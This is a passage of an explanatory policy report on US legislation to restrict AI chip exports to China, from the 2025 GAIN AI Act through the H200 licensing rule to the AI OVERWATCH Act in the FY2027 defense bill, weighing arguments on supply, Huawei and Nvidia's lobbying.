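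Chips were not the main constraint for some companies. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, telling investors on October 29 that the company had not really been short of chips in recent years: "We were short the space or the power." A day later, Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, said that the bottleneck was perhaps power and might at some point move to chips. Both companies still supported the GAIN AI Act, whose main premise was a chip shortage. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had also said in July that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years, according to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*.

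Long waits can also occur without a shortage. The technology analyst Paul Triolo argued that months of waiting may be normal for an advanced GPU. And a right to buy chips does not help startups that cannot afford them and rent computing time instead.

### Whether the H20 took capacity from American orders

Even if chips were short, selling H20s to China would harm American buyers only if making them used something that American orders needed. Nvidia said that selling the H20 had "no impact on our ability to supply other NVIDIA products". Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, told Transformer that this made little sense, since the chips share components and factories and Nvidia could make more Blackwell chips instead.

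Both could be right, because they seem to be talking about different chips. When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Selling chips that already exist takes no factory time away from other orders. The H20 was a weakened product with little appeal to buyers who could get an H200, though some American buyers might have wanted it.

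Producing new H20s, by contrast, requires processor wafers, high-bandwidth memory and packaging, all of which better chips also need. The overlap is incomplete because the Hopper and Blackwell generations use different versions of TSMC's packaging process, but TSMC can convert capacity from one to the other. Gregory Allen of CSIS said more generally that for every Nvidia chip TSMC has made since 2022, there have been many more willing buyers, so chips for China would have come at the expense of customers elsewhere.

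Hardly any trade took place to test whether sales to China delayed American orders. Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025. There is no public record of a sale to China delaying an American order that fall. The supporters' forecast about the effects of large sales was reasonable, but SA 3714 described the harm as already happening.

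Later evidence makes the forecast more plausible. Micron, one of three makers of high-bandwidth memory, said in December 2025 that it had agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 supply. In January 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that cloud companies had planned their power supplies years before and now saw TSMC's chips as the bottleneck. With memory and manufacturing capacity both so scarce, a large new run of chips for China in 2026 would probably have displaced other orders, and American companies were the biggest customers.

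Americans for Responsible Innovation also argued that the bill would work whichever side was right about supply. If there was no shortage, Nvidia could fill every American order and then export as it liked. This argument is good for the right of first refusal but weaker for the backlog test, under which a single late order could block a sale even when supply was generally ample.

### Objections to the drafting

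Many of the early complaints were about the September wording, and Banks's rewrite addressed several of them. The table compares the SIA's and ITI's objections with the November text.

| Objection to the September text | What the November text did |
|---|---|
| Licenses for sales to more than 140 additional countries (SIA) | Limited the requirement to buyers tied to countries of concern |
| Coverage of chips for gaming consoles (SIA) | Excluded chips not designed or marketed for data centers |
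| Any American could hold up a sale indefinitely by showing interest (SIA) | Set deadlines for asking and for acting on the request |
| Sellers would have to publish prices and customers (SIA) | Dropped this |
| Normal production time could count as backlog (SIA) | Counted only orders later than standard delivery times, but one was enough |
| Outdated technical limits fixed in law (SIA) | Let BIS add new limits, after 36 months |
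| Too much work for BIS (ITI) | Cut the number of licenses, but added the approval of trusted companies |

Brookings still found the rewritten text vague. A regulator might have a stricter view of standard delivery times than a chipmaker that quotes them cautiously. Other companies also do much of the production, so a backlog can develop for reasons the seller does not control, and an official may later decide that the seller should have foreseen it. The word "reasonably" gives the seller some protection against this, but how much would have depended on BIS's regulations.

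### Likeness to the Diffusion Rule, and older chips

Nvidia and CSIS both compared the bill to the Diffusion Rule. The criticism was fair for the September version, which would have required licenses across much of the world, but poor for the November version. CSIS also wrongly says the rule made chip companies keep half of their AI chip production for domestic users. The rule's 50 percent requirement applied to the computing power of American cloud companies that wanted easier access to foreign markets. The November version has nearly the same condition for trusted companies, so on this point it is closer to the Diffusion Rule than the September version was. Fedasiuk did not regard the condition as a burden, since these companies already keep most of their computing power at home.

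The complaint about older chips remained after the rewrite. CSIS argued that chips such as the H20 (its text has "G20") pose no threat to national security and that rationing them is protectionism. Reason likewise said the bill went beyond existing controls because it covered less advanced chips. But the H20 had needed a license since April 2025, so the bill would have added a condition to an existing control.

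Supporters answered that weaker chips use the same scarce memory and packaging as stronger ones. This addresses the question about supply but does not show that the H20 is dangerous. Supporters largely agreed with their critics that the bill was protectionist, since its stated purpose was to put American buyers first.

### Lost revenue

The SIA and American Action Forum both warned that the bill would reduce chipmakers' worldwide sales, which fund their research. American Action Forum cites estimates that South Korean companies could gain $21 billion in sales, European ones $15 billion and Taiwanese ones $14 billion if American companies retreated from international markets, but the bill would not have required such a retreat. Reason cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study which found that earlier export controls had reduced the market value of affected American suppliers by $130 billion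 within 20 days. That is weak evidence about the effects of a rule under which a seller that loses a Chinese order has an American one to fill.

Supporters could argue that Nvidia's revenue would hold up under the bill. During a shortage, Nvidia would sell its chips to American buyers and lose only the premium Chinese buyers would have paid, and when there was no shortage it could export them. This argument leaves out the cost of delays and of sales blocked by a small backlog.

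Brookings raised a subtler problem. A buyer who knows that someone else can step in at the last minute has less reason to spend time negotiating or to make a high offer, so a right of first refusal can lower prices even when no one uses it. Brookings thought the required public notice would make this worse and help foreign competitors. S.3150 had removed the duty to publish prices and customers, which weakens the second part of the argument, but the first part still stands. (Amazon and Microsoft are both donors to Brookings, which in this case published a view opposed to theirs.)

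### Huawei

The White House cared most about Huawei, which makes China's leading AI chips. Sacks argued that American policy should aim for the largest possible share of the world market, and that "excessive bureaucratic delays are a gift for Huawei". If Chinese companies could not rely on Nvidia, they would buy from Huawei, which would then earn more, improve faster and eventually compete abroad. ITI noted that China planned to triple its output of AI chips.

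Fedasiuk used Huawei to argue the opposite. In his view every American chip sold in China frees a Huawei chip for sale abroad.

Which of them is right depends on whether demand or production limits Huawei's sales. If Huawei has spare capacity, competition from Nvidia in China holds it back. If it already sells everything it can make, American chips give China more computing power and leave Huawei with more to export. The second case fit better in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, very few for a market of China's size. Sacks's argument gets stronger as Chinese production grows, and he expected production to grow quickly.

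Some officials also thought the bill was unnecessary because the Commerce Department could already refuse licenses, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. The department did have that power, but it had cleared the H20 in July, and the bill's supporters wanted a condition it could not waive.

Fedasiuk warned in November that if the GAIN AI Act failed, Congress would probably turn to something harsher, such as the draft SAFE Act. That bill would make the Commerce Department refuse licenses for any AI chip more powerful than the H20 for at least several months, with no exemption for trusted companies. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reported that lawmakers were already working on the SAFE Act by early December.

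## From the GAIN AI Act to the AI OVERWATCH Act, December 2025 to December 2026

On December 8, 2025, days after the GAIN AI Act failed, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China and that AMD could sell its comparable MI325X. In exchange, the US government would receive a 25 percent fee, according to an analysis on the legal site JD Supra. The fight over the act had mostly concerned the much weaker H20.

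### The H200 rule

BIS published the new policy as a regulation on January 15, 2026. The agency had previously applied a presumption of denial to chips of this class. Under the H200 rule, it reviews applications case by case if the chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the seller to promise that the United States has enough of the chip and that making it for China will not divert capacity at foundries, which are factories such as TSMC's that make chips for other companies. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers, and the chips must pass independent testing in the United States, according to a bureau press release.

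The rule also caps sales of each chip to China at half of that chip's US sales, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, puts the ceiling at nearly 900,000 H200-class chips, roughly twice the expected output of Chinese factories in 2026.

The presumption of denial still applies to chips shipped to China from other countries, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States first, where the government collects its 25 percent as a tariff. Critics have questioned whether the tariff is legal.

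Few H200s went to China. The U.S. government granted licenses in May, but in the second quarter of 2026 H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Beijing was partly responsible. Khawam reports that it told large technology companies to pause their orders, and later reportedly made some of them buy Chinese chips alongside American ones.

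### Whether the rule took up the GAIN AI Act's principles

Banks has said that the administration incorporated the "core principles of GAIN AI" into the H200 rule (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). He is right about supply, since both the bill and the rule require the seller to certify that Americans will not go short, and the rule's promise about foundries closely resembles the bill's promise about production capacity. The rule's limit on quantity goes further than anything in the bill.

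But the rule leaves out the right of first refusal. An American startup that wants H200s gets no public notice, no period to request them and no preference over the Chinese buyer. BIS can also change the rule itself, which it could not do with a law.

Warren reads the rule's conditions much more strictly than the administration does, and thinks BIS could not approve a single H200 license if it applied them in good faith. Her argument is strong for newly made chips, because TSMC's capacity was so scarce in 2026 that a new run of H200s for China would very likely have displaced American orders.

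The argument is weaker for chips already in stock. A seller could truthfully certify that there were enough H200s for Americans if its American customers had switched to Blackwell. Foundries also do not make high-bandwidth memory, so a promise about foundry capacity may not cover the memory shortage. Warren's claim is too broad, though it would probably hold for sales large enough to require new production.

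Other critics doubted that anyone could check the promises about Chinese buyers. Khawam cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, who found "significant verification challenges" because a buyer can redirect chips once they are in China. Chris McGuire, by then at the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that the only sensible policy was to ban all AI chip exports to China.

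### The House bill

On December 19, 2025, within two weeks of the H200 decision, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the first AI OVERWATCH Act, H.R. 6875. The bill would require the administration to notify Congress before licensing AI chip exports to adversaries, and would give Congress 30 days to object. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) compared the bill to congressional oversight of arms sales.

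Sacks opposed the bill. When someone on social media called it an assault on presidential authority, he replied, "Correct." In January about a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on it within two days, two of them with the same typo. Mast blamed Huang and his "paid minions", but no one has shown who organized the posts. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on January 21, according to Khawam.

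### What Banks's version would do

Banks introduced the Senate version, S.4456, on April 30 with Warren as co-lead and two more senators from each party. The bill text on Legilist divides AI chips into "restricted" chips, which BIS may never license for countries of concern, and weaker "covered" chips, which BIS may license under conditions.

The ban applies to chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, the same threshold at which case-by-case review ends under the H200 rule. It also applies to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 21 or more. The H200 has a TPP of about 16,000 and a density of about 19, below the 21,000 TPP limit and the density limit. Nvidia's B200, a standard Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000. The density limit prevents companies from getting around the ban by cutting a chip's size. Half a B200 would have a TPP of about 18,000, below the 21,000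 limit, but the same density as the whole chip, around 22.

Chips first marketed after January 1, 2026 face much lower limits, starting at a TPP of 4,800. These limits leave out memory speed, so a new chip with the H20's TPP and density but much faster memory would escape the ban, although it would still need a license as a covered chip. Khawam is therefore not quite right that the lower limits prevent chipmakers from designing future chips around the rules.

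The covered group includes the H20 and the H200. At least 30 days before approving a license for such a chip, BIS would have to send Congress the application and the proposed license, with its analysis, and certify that:

- there are enforceable ways to ensure that the buyer has not supported, and will not support, the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, even indirectly;
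- the sale will not reduce Americans' access to such chips or to their main components, including high-bandwidth memory;
- it will not harm the US lead in total installed computing power;
- it will not harm national security.

Read literally, the condition about military support would rule out most large Chinese technology companies. For example, the Defense Department lists Tencent as a Chinese military company. But the officials who want to approve a sale would also certify it, and the bill sets no penalty for a careless certification.

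The bill forbids general licenses, which permit a whole class of exports, so BIS would have to consider each sale separately. Existing licenses for covered chips would end when the bill became law. BIS would then have to refuse all new ones until 14 days after the Commerce Department gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so the freeze on the H200 could last weeks or years.

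One required part of the strategy would test Sacks's argument about Huawei. The department would have to determine whether China would stop or reduce its efforts to make its own AI chips if it could buy American ones.

S.4456 also keeps the exemption for trusted American companies with data centers abroad and appears to fix the drafting error in S.3150 by citing section 742.6 of the export regulations. It adds a requirement that these companies know who their customers are.

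### Could Congress block a license?

Under the House bill, Congress could stop a sale by passing a joint resolution during the 30 days. S.4456 as introduced has no such procedure. It sets a 30-day waiting period, extended to 60 days for applications sent to Congress in the summer, and Congress would have to pass an ordinary law in that time to stop a sale.

A president can veto a joint resolution too, which narrows the difference. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales since the 1970s. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions to block such sales, none of which succeeded. In practice, the waiting period would mainly give members of Congress time to question officials and make a sale public before it happened.

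### From seller's promise to government ban

Banks's 2025 GAIN AI Act would have required sellers to certify that American buyers came first, after which any chip could go to China if BIS agreed. His 2026 bill, S.4456, bans sales of the best chips to China even if no American buyer wants them, and requires the government to certify sales of the rest.

| | GAIN AI Act (S.3150) | H200 rule | AI OVERWATCH Act (S.4456 as introduced) |
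|---|---|---|---|
| Who certifies | Seller, to BIS | Seller, to BIS | BIS, to Congress |
| American buyers' right to purchase first | Yes | No | No |
| Test of US supply | No late American orders, and none foreseeable for 12 months | Enough US supply and no diversion of foundry capacity | No harm to Americans' access to chips or components |
| Limit on quantity | None | Half of US sales | None |
| Chips stronger than the H200 | BIS may license them | Presumption of denial | Banned |

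This change makes the bill fit Banks's military argument much better, but supporters still describe it partly in the old terms. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) argues that American orders "should come before China". The certification on supply serves that aim, but it doesn't give individual American buyers a right to chips.

FDD Action also warns that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. That is more than three times what Khawam calculates the H200 rule would allow, and actual sales were far lower, so the estimate is more useful as a warning about looser future rules.

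### Into the FY2027 defense bill

Banks again tried to use the annual defense bill. On July 14, 2026, he announced that the Senate's version included the AI OVERWATCH Act, though Wicker had only agreed to put it in his manager's amendment, a package of changes that a committee chairman offers to the bill. Democrats voted against starting debate the same day because of the Iran war and the bill's cost, according to a news article in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026).

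The package also included two related bills. The Chip Security Act, led by Tom Cotton, would require ways to track the location of exported AI chips and require exporters to report diversion or tampering. The MATCH Act, led by Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and apply US controls to companies from allied countries that refused.

According to the July article, negotiators had shortened the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months. The two-year ban presumably came from a later draft than the text Banks introduced in April, which set no end date for the ban but kept BIS from changing the technical limits for at least two years after the strategy. If Trump signed the bill in late December 2026 and the 18 months began then, the ban would end in June 2028, about seven months before he leaves office. A two-year ban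 would last until almost the end of his term.

The certification also seems to have changed. According to Banks's July summary, the Commerce Department would certify that a sale will not undermine US supply, divert foundry capacity, violate existing controls on users and uses, or let unauthorized people use the chips remotely. The foundry condition comes from the H200 rule. Complying with existing controls is an easier standard than showing that a buyer will never support the Chinese military, even indirectly. However, the remote access condition addresses the rental of computing time, which was a gap in the April text.

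### The autumn lobbying

The House passed its defense bill, but by mid-October the Senate's bill had not gone beyond the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The delay gave opponents several months to work against the chip measures.

Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the controls, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). In September, ITI, which had also opposed the GAIN AI Act, led a letter against the Chip Security Act, arguing that location tracking would reinforce a perception abroad that American products "cannot be trusted". Roll Call reported that Anthropic was a notable exception to the industry's opposition.

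The White House was less openly involved than in 2025. By mid-July it had not taken a public position on the three bills. When Senate Democrats demanded votes on chip legislation during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, White House spokesperson Kush Desai defended the administration's controls as the most rigorous in modern history. He did not endorse the bills or threaten a veto in his statement.

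Republican support grew in November. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) described a bipartisan "eruption of anti-Nvidia sentiment" in Congress. News reports had raised questions about whether Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, had diverted chips to China. A woman Huang had personal contact with was also alleged to have ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang denies giving her any sensitive or confidential information and says he did not believe she was a spy. The allegations are unproven, but they made it harder for members of Congress to rely on Nvidia's assurances about who received its chips.

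On December 3, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill, and only Scott's approval was still needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The GAIN AI Act never had that kind of agreement from the House in 2025.

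Negotiators had not released the final text as of December 5, so the terms could still change. Faisal describes a version with the 18-month ban, a limit on remote access that Dave McCormick supported, and a 30-day window for Congress to block licenses for other advanced chips.

### Huang's testimony and Nvidia's change of position

Scott gave his approval shortly before opening a Banking Committee hearing with Huang. Huang acknowledged there that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he had told reporters in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. Some lawmakers accused him of lying about Nvidia's sales in China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

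Huang told the committee in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that America "should always have access to the most advanced chips first" and have more of them than any other country. This is very close to the principle behind the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had fought in 2025.

Banks took this as a reversal. He told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Faisal reports that Huang answered that he did not recall the comment. Banks's figure matches Nvidia's total federal lobbying spending in 2025, so he probably overstated how much went toward fighting his bill.

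Huang had not endorsed a bill either. In his statement, he supported American priority as a principle but did not say whether the law should enforce it. He also called for the world to build its AI infrastructure on American technology, which was Sacks's main argument for exports. A company can hold both views if it expects to make enough chips for everyone. But the AI OVERWATCH Act would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips to China even after it had filled every American order.

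Nvidia's practical changes dealt with smuggling. Three days before the hearing, it announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. Huang also told senators that no company could stop smuggling alone. These steps bring Nvidia closer to the aim of the Chip Security Act, though Nvidia can change its own policy more easily than Congress can change a law.

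The ban may also cost Nvidia less than the earlier fight suggested. Faisal reports that the company had stopped selling H200s under its licenses and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its latest quarter. The administration was already not allowing Blackwell sales, so the bill would mainly keep it from allowing them later.

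### Banks at the Reagan forum

On December 5 Banks spoke at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. He called the hearing the most bipartisan he had ever been part of and said it had shown why Congress should pass the chip measures "now". He disputed Huang's testimony that Huang had only recently seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly, saying it contradicted what Huang told senators in private. Banks said the aim was not to destroy "a great American company" (IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026)).

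Banks cited the forum's new survey as evidence that more than 60 percent of Americans opposed sending the highest-end chips to China. On the survey's closest question, 57 percent supported strict limits on selling the most advanced American AI chips to China, and 36 percent opposed them. The figure above 60 percent came from a broader question about priorities, according to IANS. On that question, 64 percent wanted chip trade policy to focus on preventing China from gaining a military advantage in advanced AI, while 24 percent preferred to let American companies sell their technology abroad.
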